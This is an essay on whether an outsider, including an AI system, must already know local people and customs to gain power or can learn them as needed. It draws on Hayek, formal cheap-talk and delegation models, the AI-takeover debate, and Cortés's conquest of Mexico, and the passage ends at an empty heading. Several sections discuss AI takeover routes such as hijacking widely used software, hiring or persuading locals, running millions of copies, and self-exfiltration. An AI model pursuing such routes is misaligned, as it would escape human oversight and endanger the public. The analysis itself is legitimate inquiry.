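# Does strategic advantage require detailed local knowledge, or only the ability to acquire it when needed?

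## The two positions and what separates them

An outsider is an actor that seeks power in a place whose people and customs it does not know. Invading armies, trading companies and spy agencies have all been outsiders, and an AI system could be one. An outsider can learn from published sources what a country's ministries, banks and largest firms are and who runs them, but not who settles land quarrels in a given district, which of two rival traders the police listen to, or whose brother-in-law works the border post. The dispute is about whether an outsider must have this local knowledge before it can gain power, or only needs a way to acquire it once a plan depends on it.

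Strategic advantage here means an outsider's ability to get its way against opposition on matters that decide who holds power. Much of the recent writing on the question comes from the debate over whether an advanced AI system could take control from humans. Critics of that scenario argue that control depends on scattered knowledge of particular people and places, which is slow to gather and easy to falsify. Their opponents think a capable enough actor can learn what it needs as it goes.

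### Terms

The facts about the district are long-tail knowledge, which covers the many people, places and arrangements that each appear rarely in writing. Most of what people write about a country concerns a few subjects, such as the capital and the biggest bank. The long tail, a term from statistics, is the many villages, families and informal deals that get a line each or nothing. Some of this is tacit knowledge, know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words.

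Acquisition on demand means learning a local fact only when one needs it, by searching, observing, paying or asking. The outsider usually has to rely on other people for this. An informant is a local person who gives the outsider information. An intermediary is a local person or body that acts and makes decisions on the outsider's behalf, such as a hired manager, an allied chief, or a police force that stays at its posts under a new government. Besides being misled by a bad informant, the outsider risks having a bad intermediary use its own authority against it. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, described this problem in an essay quoted at the online magazine Persuasion, writing that organisations have to delegate, "but in doing so they risk losing control of agent behavior". He thinks no design maximises both autonomy and central control.

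A chokepoint is a point in a network, such as a port or a payment system, that many others must pass through and few can replace. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that states can use chokepoints as weapons. Chokepoints are few and mostly well documented, so an outsider can find them without knowing anything about the districts.

Control can take the form of seizure, rule or denial. Seizure is taking a position, such as a palace, a ministry or a company's board. Rule is governing from that position over time, which means collecting taxes, keeping order and getting people to carry out instructions they dislike. Denial is stopping others from doing something, such as moving money or shipping grain. As a first guess, rule requires the most local knowledge and denial the least, since whoever holds a bridge can block it without knowing who wants to cross. But denial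 can also fail for lack of local knowledge, for example if smugglers know a ford that the holder of the bridge has never heard of.

Writers on AI often fail to distinguish these kinds. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts listed gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe. She objected that the argument uses "control" and "power" vaguely, and that one party can sometimes gain control without reducing another's.

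### The case for local knowledge

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, made the case in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a November 2023 essay in the newsletter Understanding AI. He argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that an AI far more capable than people might escape its makers and take over.

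Lee thinks chess has misled people. Both players see the whole board and the rules are few, so better algorithms and more computing power always improve play. Running an organisation or fighting a war depends at least as much on knowledge, which does not transfer in the way computing power does. Knowing French literature, for example, does not help an AI design a rocket. Rocket firms know about rockets, chip firms know about chips, and armies and their suppliers know about weapons and have no reason to share what they know with a rogue machine. Lee therefore expects many AI systems with different strengths and no single winner. He likens believers in an AI takeover to the central planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised in 1945 for ignoring knowledge that only people on the spot have. Much of what matters economically, Lee writes, is "locked up in the brains and private databases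 of millions" of people and organisations.

This shows only that the knowledge is missing from public text, not that an outsider couldn't get it by asking. A reader raised this objection in the comments under the essay, asking what would stop an AI from persuading the people who have this knowledge to help it. Lee answered that important information is scattered in small pieces across an organisation or industry, and that workers could not put some of it into words even if they tried. Lee thought an AI might well get people to help, but not much faster than a human could. Lee added that if many people at one company start getting "weirdly specific questions from a stranger", the company will probably notice the pattern and tell its staff to stop talking.

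Even a clever outsider risks raising the alarm by asking questions, and the risk accumulates. If each question carries an independent 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance of asking *n* questions unnoticed is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 90 per cent for 10 questions and about 5 per cent for 300. The outsider's real position is worse than this suggests, because colleagues compare notes and the risk per question should climb as the questions accumulate. But a questioner who passes for a customer or a new colleague may run a far smaller risk each time. At one chance in ten thousand per question, the outsider has a 97 per cent chance of asking all 300 unnoticed. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many facts a plan needs and how ordinary the questions look.

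In an Understanding AI thread under another of his essays, Lee extends the exposure argument to physical projects. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers that sets out to build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and ask what the factory is for. Recruits will work out what they are making, and some will report it. A deserted Pacific island would first need a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small clandestine workshops could make small arms but would struggle with heavy equipment. None of these obstacles comes from ignorance, since even an AI that knew the whole planning code would have to reveal itself to people who could refuse it.

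Fukuyama's best-known example, from *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), is similar. He recalls an engineer at a leading AI firm suggesting that AI would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more for one. Unionised workers at the water authority fear automation, shopkeepers do not want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. Many cities also have water mafias, armed groups that buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama grants that a superintelligent machine may understand these obstacles but says it will have "no way of overcoming" them.

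In the water story, Fukuyama grants the machine the knowledge it needs but not the cooperation of the people who lose by the plan, though the story is sometimes read as an argument about missing knowledge. "No way" is too strong, since human governments do sometimes buy off a union or break a mafia, and Fukuyama gives no reason why an AI with money and allies could not. The example also concerns economic growth, and a water system is a hard test because so many people have to go along with it. Someone who wanted only to interrupt the city's supply would not need their consent. Fukuyama does acknowledge the dangers, and in *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), which RealClearBooks carried that June, reports having come to appreciate them better.

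Lee's argument has changed since 2023. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Lee expects progress over the next decade to be fast enough that superhuman AI deserves serious thought now. Lee says little in the review about scattered private knowledge, relying instead on the unpredictability of wars and elections, the slowness of real-world experiments, and the resources that governments and large firms already hold. Lee points out that the physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers of Bletchley Park helped to win a war, but none of them gained much political power. Lee also argues that people facing a hostile AI could take advice from the second-best AI. This bears on local knowledge too, because defenders who know the district are harder to surprise if they also have a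 good adviser.

### The case for learning on demand

The opposing case is made mostly in replies, though Daniel Kokotajlo's essay on the conquistadors argues it from history. The case starts from the observation that a society's power is more concentrated than its knowledge. A commenter in the Understanding AI thread on physical projects gave two examples. Workers in an Amazon warehouse pick and pack items as the software directs, so whoever controls the software can ship what they like without knowing anything about the workers. Whoever controls Google Maps can send drivers into traffic jams or away from polling places. On this view, an AI needs no loyal conspirators if it can take over systems whose directions millions of people already follow.

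Lee called the examples good but could not see how traffic jams and toy drones could let an AI take over the world. The commenter replied that it depends on what "taking over the world" means, since the AI might only want to make it harder for certain people to vote, travel or get to meetings. The commenter was describing control through obstruction, and perhaps a gradual shift in politics, while Lee was asking how an AI could seize control of the whole world.

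Outsiders can also hire local people. Another commenter in that thread noted that anyone can earn money at a remote job and pay people to do things in cities they will never visit. Hiring is a stronger answer to the local-knowledge position than asking, because the outsider never has to learn the fact. A local lawyer already knows which clerk to see, and the client pays for the result. But a client who cannot judge the lawyer's work cannot easily tell whether the lawyer is also working for the other side.

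As for the suspicious company, a commenter under Lee's 2023 essay asked whether large organisations have really been so good at resisting phishing, fraudulent messages that trick staff into giving up passwords or money, now that language models write convincing official prose. The objection is fair, since it shows that a stranger need not look like one, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A phisher wants one of a few standard things and can get it from whichever of ten thousand employees slips first, while an outsider who needs to know why two provincial officials stopped speaking may have only three people to ask.

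Chris M, a commenter in the same discussion, argued that an AI no smarter than a person would still be tireless and perhaps hundreds of times faster, and could run as millions of copies that divide up the work and pay or persuade people to do the physical tasks. Lee replied that somebody still has to build and test the rocket, which drew a concession that this counts against the very fastest scenarios. Another participant argued that an AI could still need tests, as long as it needed few enough and did them quickly enough to outmanoeuvre the people opposing it. On this view, even a slow learner could win if its opponents were slower. However, the local population has much less to learn about its own district, which gives it an advantage.

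When Lee interviewed him for the essay, Bostrom gave a different sort of reply about the trial and error that new technology requires. He said that a smarter designer would see more of the possible designs and could choose one that works whatever the unmeasured quantities turn out to be, much as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them. Lee was not persuaded that good ideas save so much labour. Applied to politics, though, Bostrom's suggestion gives the outsider a third option besides already knowing a local fact or learning it when needed, which is to look for a plan that does not depend on that fact. For example, blocking a country's access to a payment system affects debtors even if the blocker never learns their names. It is much less clear whether such plans exist for ruling a district rather than cutting it off.

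Grace takes a position between the two camps, accepting most of what the on-demand side says about information but doubting that power follows from it. People inherit a great deal from their society without reading it, by copying habits, learning from one another and using objects that embody other people's work. A factory, for example, lets its owner profit from know-how that the owner may never have seen written down. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at extracting what a society knows, given the same opportunities. But a person's power also depends on being employed, trusted, paid or elected, and people may refuse to grant an AI any of that.

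### Superintelligent and omniscient

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing being much more capable than people with knowing everything. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023) examines the limits that chaos theory sets on prediction. In a chaotic system, any error in measuring the starting state grows exponentially. If the error becomes ten times larger every few days, an instrument ten times more precise extends the forecast by only those few days, and one a hundred times more precise extends it by twice as long. Weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable in the same way, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods.

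Commenters answered that people cope with weather mainly by preparing for whatever comes, and that a capable planner would choose plans that do not require predicting unpredictable events. One objected that the post had combined two separate claims: that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, and that there is little room for improvement above human ability. The first can be true even if the second is false.

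Chaos is a poor model for most long-tail knowledge, because people already have that knowledge and nobody needs to forecast it. Several thousand people in a district, for example, already know who settles land quarrels there. The more useful point in that discussion was that someone who watches a system closely and corrects it often can cancel an intruder's influence with far less intelligence than the intruder has, unless the intruder can disable the watcher first. A village that sees the tax collector every day has this advantage over a government that reads a report every quarter. The advantage helps more against ongoing rule than against a seizure of power, which may be over before anyone has corrected anything.

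A commenter on *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball, suggested asking which dangerous acts are too difficult for any amount of intelligence and effort. The commenter thought biological attack might be one, but that persuasion, scheming and an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers clearly were not. These acts are all ways to get started, and the list doesn't cover what an AI could govern afterwards.

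### What must be known, and by whom

Lee is mostly right about how much local knowledge there is. A country runs each day on an enormous number of local facts, most of which nobody has written down. That does not mean whoever holds power there must know them. Presidents and chief executives do not know who settles quarrels in the districts, but they govern through people who do. Their subordinates already have some reason to obey them, while an outsider usually has to find people with local knowledge and give them a reason to obey.

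The on-demand side is mostly addressing a different question, how much one actor must know in advance, and it has good reasons for thinking the amount can be small. That leaves open whether the rest will arrive in time and whether it will be true, since informants have interests of their own. The outsider may also not know what to ask. An actor that has never heard of a council of elders will not ask who sits on it, however fast it can learn.

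Between what a plan requires and what the outsider already has lies a gap, and the real disagreement is about the price of closing it. General argument does not fix that price, which probably differs for a coup, a colony and a blockade. The same four questions apply to Cortés in Mexico in 1519 and to an AI agent running a café in Stockholm in 2026:

1. What did the outsider know at the start? An actor that arrived with years of experience nearby is weak evidence for learning on demand.
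2. How did it learn the rest: by searching, watching, paying or asking, and from whom?
3. What did the learning cost in time, in error and in exposure? Exposure includes the warning that questions give to opponents and the hold that informants and intermediaries gain over the outsider.
4. Did the outsider end up with seizure, with lasting rule, or only with the power to deny?

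## Models of when a centre can rely on what locals tell it

Lee took the idea of scattered knowledge from a dispute about economic planning. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board could have the information, because much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent whose whole expertise is knowing about temporary opportunities. Statistics cannot convey such facts to the centre, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The facts also change from day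 to day.

Hayek concluded that local knowledge is useful only if the decisions that depend on it are left to the person who has it or "made with his active coöperation". An outsider can likewise either hand the decision to a local intermediary or keep the decision and ask an informant.

But Hayek was asking which arrangement makes the best use of a society's resources, and someone can hold power while using resources badly. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine rely on Hayek to argue that a centrally run AI economy would need surveillance of almost everything. They concede, however, in a footnote to *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025) that "you can take over the world without being able to optimize it well", and point out that many governments rule a territory while badly mismanaging it.

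In Hayek's best-known example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of users economise on tin without knowing what happened or who else is affected. This slightly supports the other side, because an actor that deliberately closed a tin mine would change the behaviour of all those users without being able to identify any of them. That fits the guess that denial needs the least local knowledge. The effect might not last, though, because the higher price would also reward anyone who found a substitute or another mine.

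### Headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned Hayek's argument into a formal model to examine how the argument changes if AI can absorb most of what people know. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. Each café is an asset that either headquarters or its manager can own.

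The parties first agree on who owns what. Each then puts effort into the business, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify this effort. Finally they produce something and bargain over the proceeds. Ownership determines what each party could still do if the bargaining failed, and a manager who would be left with nothing has less reason to make the effort.

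Two numbers describe the business:

- λ (lambda), which is at least 1, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one.
- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures the manager's independence. It is the fraction of the extra output from a manager's effort that would remain if the manager worked without headquarters.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which they could join one at a time. Three parties can join in six orders. In two of them, a given manager comes last, when all the assets are already in the business, so ownership makes no difference. In one, the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's effort is then worth λ times what it would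 be worth with one café. In the other three, the manager joins before headquarters and can produce only what is possible alone, which is α for an owner and nothing for an employee.

The manager's incentive is therefore λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership, leaving out the part that is the same in both. Multiplying by six gives Proposition 1, which states that central ownership produces more in total if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, this condition holds when joint direction makes effort more than 60 per cent more productive. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it owns the cafés. If its effort matters a great deal, central ownership can be better even below the threshold.

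Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge to the model as a second asset belonging to each manager, and assume that a café is worthless without the knowledge that goes with it. If the knowledge cannot be transferred, headquarters gains nothing by owning both cafés when it has only one manager on its side, because it cannot run the other café. The factor λ drops out of the comparison, but the manager's loss of independence remains. The parties therefore produce more when the managers own the cafés if local knowledge cannot be transferred (Proposition 2), which formalises Hayek's conclusion.

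If AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, the café and its knowledge can be transferred together and Proposition 1 applies again. Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If it can process the assets of only K of N otherwise identical managers, the threshold becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). With 100 managers and α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 1.2 if headquarters can process everything, about 2.4 if it can process half, and about 12 if it can process a tenth. More computing power therefore favours the centre even when the knowledge has not changed.

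Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers have increased their share of the market from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Many things besides information technology could have contributed to that growth. A biscuit shop is also an easy case, because its tills record what a manager would otherwise have to report and customers rarely try to hide what they buy.

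They also list forces that could keep decisions local:

- People still read faces and voices better than machines in some settings, and they learn more from a few examples.
- Machine-learning systems are weakest in the long tail.
- Messages take time. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions itself.
- Even machines cannot write contracts that cover every contingency, so a local AI agent may need some discretion.
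- Laws on competition, privacy and professional licensing can limit central control, and people may simply want a human judge or pilot.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these to matter less as AI improves, but they accept that local decision-making may keep an advantage in turbulent periods. An outsider's first months in power are likely to be turbulent.

Another reason the model is a poor guide to conquest is that its parties choose the ownership arrangement together, and the best arrangement is the one that produces the most in total. An outsider that takes the cafés by force may be content with a large share of a smaller output. Proposition 2 implies that the outsider will waste much of what it has taken because it lacks local knowledge, but this waste does not prevent it from ruling.

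### Tacit knowledge and knowledge that does not exist yet

Some of Hayek's admirers deny that AI could make local knowledge transferable. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, which answers Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, describes a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She is reacting to posture, rhythm of speech and a history of earlier meetings, and could not list the cues. A model trained on recordings might learn to detect the same cases, but somebody would have to choose what to record, and that choice would rely on the judgment the model is meant to replace.

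The institute admits that people once said similar things about driving, and that cars now drive themselves. It replies that driving is mostly perception and movement, while lending depends on intentions and social meanings. The difference is real, but it doesn't establish that a machine could never learn to lend, since the bank manager had to learn it too.

Its second argument, that some knowledge comes into existence only when somebody acts, is harder to answer. When Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Customers discovered they wanted one after seeing it. Similarly, nobody in a district may know how people will respond to a new tax until an official tries to collect it. An outsider cannot buy this answer from an informant and has to experiment, which takes time and exposes its plans. But the locals don't have the answer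 either, so they lose some of their usual advantage.

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines adopted Hayek's argument. Its paper *The Future Worth Building Is Human* says central planning failed because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and held by the people who acquired it at work. On this account, AI can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics because the goals are fixed and nothing is hidden, whereas a shopkeeper rearranging the shelves relies on know-how that changes with each day's trade. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it builds tools for customers to train models on their own knowledge. It also warns that a power needing nothing from people would stop caring about them, so it evidently does not regard local knowledge as a guarantee against concentrated power.

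### The biased adviser

A chief who knows how much grain a village can spare may write down a smaller figure. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig exclude this problem by assuming that once knowledge can be written down, it reaches headquarters intact. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of it. An adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not, and sends a message about it. The decision-maker cannot check the message, and the adviser faces no direct penalty for lying. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

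Suppose a commander from abroad must decide how many soldiers to station in a district. The best number for the commander lies on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the whole reserve), and the commander considers every value equally likely. A local chief knows this number but always wants slightly more soldiers, by an amount b, the chief's bias. The commander knows b. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the number chosen and the number that person wanted.

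The chief cannot simply tell the truth, because if the commander believed every report, the chief would add b to the true value and get exactly the garrison he wanted. The commander would anticipate this and stop taking reports at face value. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention and, instead of admitting it, says this conflict is really serious.

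Vague messages can still be believable. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. For the example with equally likely values and squared losses, Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Cheap Talk*, his MIT lecture notes, that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. If the first interval has length *a*, the total length of N intervals is N*a* + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since *a* must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1.

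If b = 0.05, three messages give 0.6, which is below 1, but four give 1.2. The chief can therefore say "low", "middle" or "high", with cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47. The commander responds with the midpoint of the interval, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

The chief would gain from exaggerating a little, but the gaps between these responses mean he can only exaggerate a lot, so he reports truthfully. If the right value is 0.10, for example, he would like 0.15. Saying "low" gets him 0.07, which is 0.08 too little, and saying "middle" gets him 0.30, which is 0.15 too much, so he says "low".

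The top interval covers more than half the scale. Since the chief tends to exaggerate, the commander learns least from a report that the situation is serious. This is unfortunate for an outsider, who probably needs precise information most when trouble is serious.

At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two messages are impossible and the commander learns nothing. A small bias does not guarantee useful advice either, because there is always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the chief's words carry no information and the commander ignores them. If the commander ignores the chief, the chief has no reason to say anything informative, and the commander's distrust is then justified.

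### Asking or handing over the decision

The commander could also let the chief decide. The chief would choose a garrison that is too large by b, giving the commander a loss of b². When b is 0.05, this loss is 0.0025, compared with an expected loss of about 0.016 from asking the chief. If the commander did neither and always sent half the reserve, the expected loss would be about 0.083.

| Bias b | Messages possible | Expected loss from asking | Loss from letting the local decide |
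|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Asking does worse than delegating because the commander has reason to distrust the chief, so the chief can credibly give him only vague information. If the chief decides instead, his bias makes the decision only slightly worse. In this example, delegation is better whenever asking would reveal anything at all, and it remains better up to a bias of about 0.29, above which the commander should decide alone. Dessein (2002) showed more generally, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that a decision-maker does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask that agent, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty.

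Suppose the commander's own scouts have already narrowed the right garrison to a range of 0.1, with every value in it equally likely. Choosing the middle of that range loses 0.0008 on average, less than the 0.0025 lost by delegating. With a bias of 0.05, the commander should take back the decision once the range is narrower than about 0.17. An outsider who learns on demand therefore has most reason to delegate at the beginning, when it knows least. Whatever it can observe for itself reduces its dependence on intermediaries.

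This helps to explain why outsiders often recruit local rulers and officials as well as informants. Britain, for example, delegated on a large scale in south-eastern Nigeria, where it ruled indirectly through appointed chiefs.

Dessein found that a decision-maker who lets the local decide but keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict between them is extreme. The likely reason is that a local who expects to be overruled slants proposals, just as an adviser slants reports. For delegation to work, the outsider has to accept decisions it would have made differently. That is a difficult promise for a commander with an army to keep, and a chief may reasonably doubt it.

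Asking an expert can be better than delegating the decision. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to find out. An expert who will make the decision gathers information that serves the expert's own interests, while one who has to persuade somebody else knows that the listener will discount self-serving information, and may therefore gather facts that are equally useful to both. In that case, asking is better. For some yes-or-no decisions, according to *Accept or Reject*, a paper on project approval, an uninformed decision-maker who receives a useful recommendation gets the same outcome as one who delegates.

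A centre can also benefit from delegating only some decisions. Alonso's *Strategic control and strategic communication* (2009) found that giving an agent control over one activity can improve what the agent reports about another, if each activity makes the other more valuable. For example, letting a chief run the market might make him more candid about which road to repair. If the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes the reports worse.

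An outsider can lose control of decisions while keeping the right to make them. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In its model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which projects are good. If the superior succeeds, the superior chooses a project. Otherwise, picking blindly is too risky because some projects are terrible, so the superior approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, provided their interests are close enough.

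If the superior learns the answer 30 per cent of the time and the subordinate 80 per cent, independently of each other, the superior's choice prevails in 30 per cent of cases and the subordinate's in 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8). In the other 14 per cent, neither knows enough to act. The superior has formal authority in every case, including those the subordinate decides. Closer supervision would raise the superior's share, but it would also discourage the subordinate from finding anything out, since the effort would be wasted whenever the superior stepped in. Someone who seizes a governor's office gains formal authority at once, but their real authority depends on how often they know enough to refuse a recommendation.

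### Several informants

An outsider can also ask more than one person. Suppose two advisers both know the right answer, and the outsider threatens to respond to conflicting reports with a decision both would hate. Neither adviser then gains by lying while the other is truthful, and Wolitzky's notes show that the outsider can in principle learn everything.

This depends on both advisers seeing exactly the same thing, since otherwise an honest mistake looks like a lie. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, required the result to survive small errors in what the advisers observe, and found that the advisers again reveal only part of the truth. The best advisers to choose are still those with small biases in opposite directions. If a chief always wants a larger garrison and a merchant who pays for it always wants a smaller one, the commander can give weight to the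 chief when he says few soldiers are needed, and to the merchant when he says many are.

Cross-checking works less well for long-tail knowledge, because often only one person knows the fact. *Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, studies advisers who each hold a different piece of an answer, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Cheap talk reveals nothing when they all report to a single listener, but it can reveal everything when there are several listeners. An outsider who collects scattered facts in private is like the single listener, so adding informants would not help in that setting.

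### Ignorance, fear and force

These models assume that the adviser knows the answer, but a real informant may be repeating a rumour or guessing to earn a fee. Choosing a more competent adviser does not fully solve this, since Hafer and Landa (2025), in *Advice and Competence*, found tensions between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect.

The commander in the example also knows the chief's bias and the full range of possible answers, but real outsiders often know neither. The CIA, for example, badly misjudged the bias of the false agents Cuba ran against it. A listener who makes this mistake discounts every message by the wrong amount, so the arithmetic gives no protection. A commander who doesn't know the range of possible answers may ask the chief how many soldiers to send when it would be more useful to ask whom to negotiate with.

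None of the models includes violence. An outsider who can punish lies should get better information if it can check the answers later. If it cannot, a frightened informant is safest saying whatever the outsider already believes. The outsider's opponents can also make threats, so even an informant who wants exactly what the outsider wants, with a bias of zero, may keep quiet if the neighbours kill people who talk.

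Delegation is also riskier when force is involved. The loss of 0.0025 is for one decision about one garrison, but an intermediary who collects taxes and commands armed men for ten years acquires money and followers, and might use them against the outsider who appointed him.

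## Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521

In 1519 much of central Mexico paid tribute to the Aztec empire. Moctezuma ruled its strongest city, Tenochtitlan, which had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants and stood on an island in a lake, where Mexico City is now. As Gardiner explains in *The Aztec Empire*, the empire let conquered towns keep their own governments and customs, and held them mainly by making revolt look hopeless.

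Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, having sailed from Cuba without its governor's permission. Elliott (1986) writes in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V* that he faced "an enemy of unknown character and strength". Within days he learned from a local chief that a powerful ruler lived somewhere inland. Elliott considers this the fact Cortés most needed, because it gave him a single objective. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, fell in August 1521.

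Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses the conquest to argue that an AI could take over without godlike powers. He writes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region despite "having very little data about the world when the conquest begins". That describes Cortés's knowledge of Mexico fairly well, but he had lived in the Caribbean since 1504 and had taken part in the conquest of Cuba, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's 2019 review of Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. So he arrived knowing how Spaniards had taken over other places, but had to learn which people and quarrels mattered in Mexico.

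### The interpreters

Cortés spoke only Spanish. In Yucatán he picked up Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya and knew their language. A few weeks later he defeated the people of Tabasco, who gave him twenty captive women, according to a Macmillan history textbook. One of them, whom the Spaniards baptised Marina and Nahuatl speakers called Malintzin, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Aguilar could now translate Cortés's Spanish into Maya for Malintzin, who put it into Nahuatl, in what the Center for History and New Media calls "perilous and delicate acts of translation".

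On the coast, people spoke Totonac, which neither Aguilar nor Malintzin could translate. HistoricalMX's *Hernán Cortés's translator Malintzin* relates that Malintzin knew the Totonacs paid tribute to Moctezuma, so she asked whether anyone there spoke Nahuatl. Cortés would not have known to ask this. Malintzin soon learned Spanish, which made Aguilar unnecessary, and Cortés relied on her translations and advice until 1526.

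Cortés was lucky to find Malintzin, and from then on nearly everything he learned passed through her. Historians know so little about her that they cannot establish her original name, according to the American Historical Association's *Who Was Malinche*. They can hardly say, then, whether she slanted her translations, and Cortés could not check them.

### Grievances at Cempoala, war at Tlaxcala

The main first-hand source for what followed is the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, written in October 1520. Cortés reported that people in the Totonac town of Cempoala told him Moctezuma had recently subdued them by force and took their sons for sacrifice, and that they asked for his protection. Their grievance was among the most useful things he learned in Mexico, and he learned it with little effort, because people with a grievance have good reason to tell it to an armed stranger.

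The next advice Cortés took led to losses. Subjects of Moctezuma offered to guide him to the capital through friendly country, and warned him to keep out of Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy at war with the empire. The Cempoalans said that the guides would lead him into a trap and that the Tlaxcalans would welcome him. Cortés believed the Cempoalans because he had "formed a more favorable opinion of them". He sent four messengers ahead, waited eight days for an answer, and set out for Tlaxcala when none came.

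The Tlaxcalans attacked Cortés. In his letter he admits to almost no losses, but Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, draws on the memoir of the soldier Bernal Díaz to estimate that more than 45 Spaniards died and about 250 remained, not all of them fit. Hassig thinks a longer war would have destroyed the Spaniards.

During the fighting Cortés became better at checking what people told him. When fifty Tlaxcalans visited his camp with food, the Cempoalans said they were spies. Cortés took one aside and threatened him until he confessed that an army was waiting to attack that night. He then questioned five or six more separately and got the same story. He sent all fifty home with their hands cut off, and rode out to break up the attack when it came. The method worked because several people knew the same fact, had no chance to agree on a lie, and described something that would happen within hours.

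The war with Tlaxcala ended because of a rivalry Cortés knew nothing about. Tlaxcala had four provinces, each with its own king, and two of them competed for leadership. King Maxixcatl ruled one, which had the main market, and Xicotencatl the Younger, heir to the other, commanded the army. When the army failed to win quickly, the council voted for peace, and when Xicotencatl refused to stop fighting, Maxixcatl's general took his troops home. Hassig adds that the council had seen Spanish horses and guns break up infantry formations, which would be valuable alongside Tlaxcala's own much larger army. Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, gives more weight to fear, pointing to Cortés's boast of burning more than ten villages, after which the Tlaxcalans sued for peace. Both explanations can be true, since burnt villages would have strengthened Maxixcatl's case for peace.

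Moctezuma's envoys had joined the Spanish camp by then. They told Cortés not to trust the Tlaxcalans, and the Tlaxcalans told him not to trust the envoys. He wrote that he "was not a little pleased", thanked each side in private, and let each believe he preferred it. In the formal models, too, the best advisers are those with opposite biases, but a listener who wants to start a war can benefit from their disagreement without working out who is right.

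### The report at Cholula

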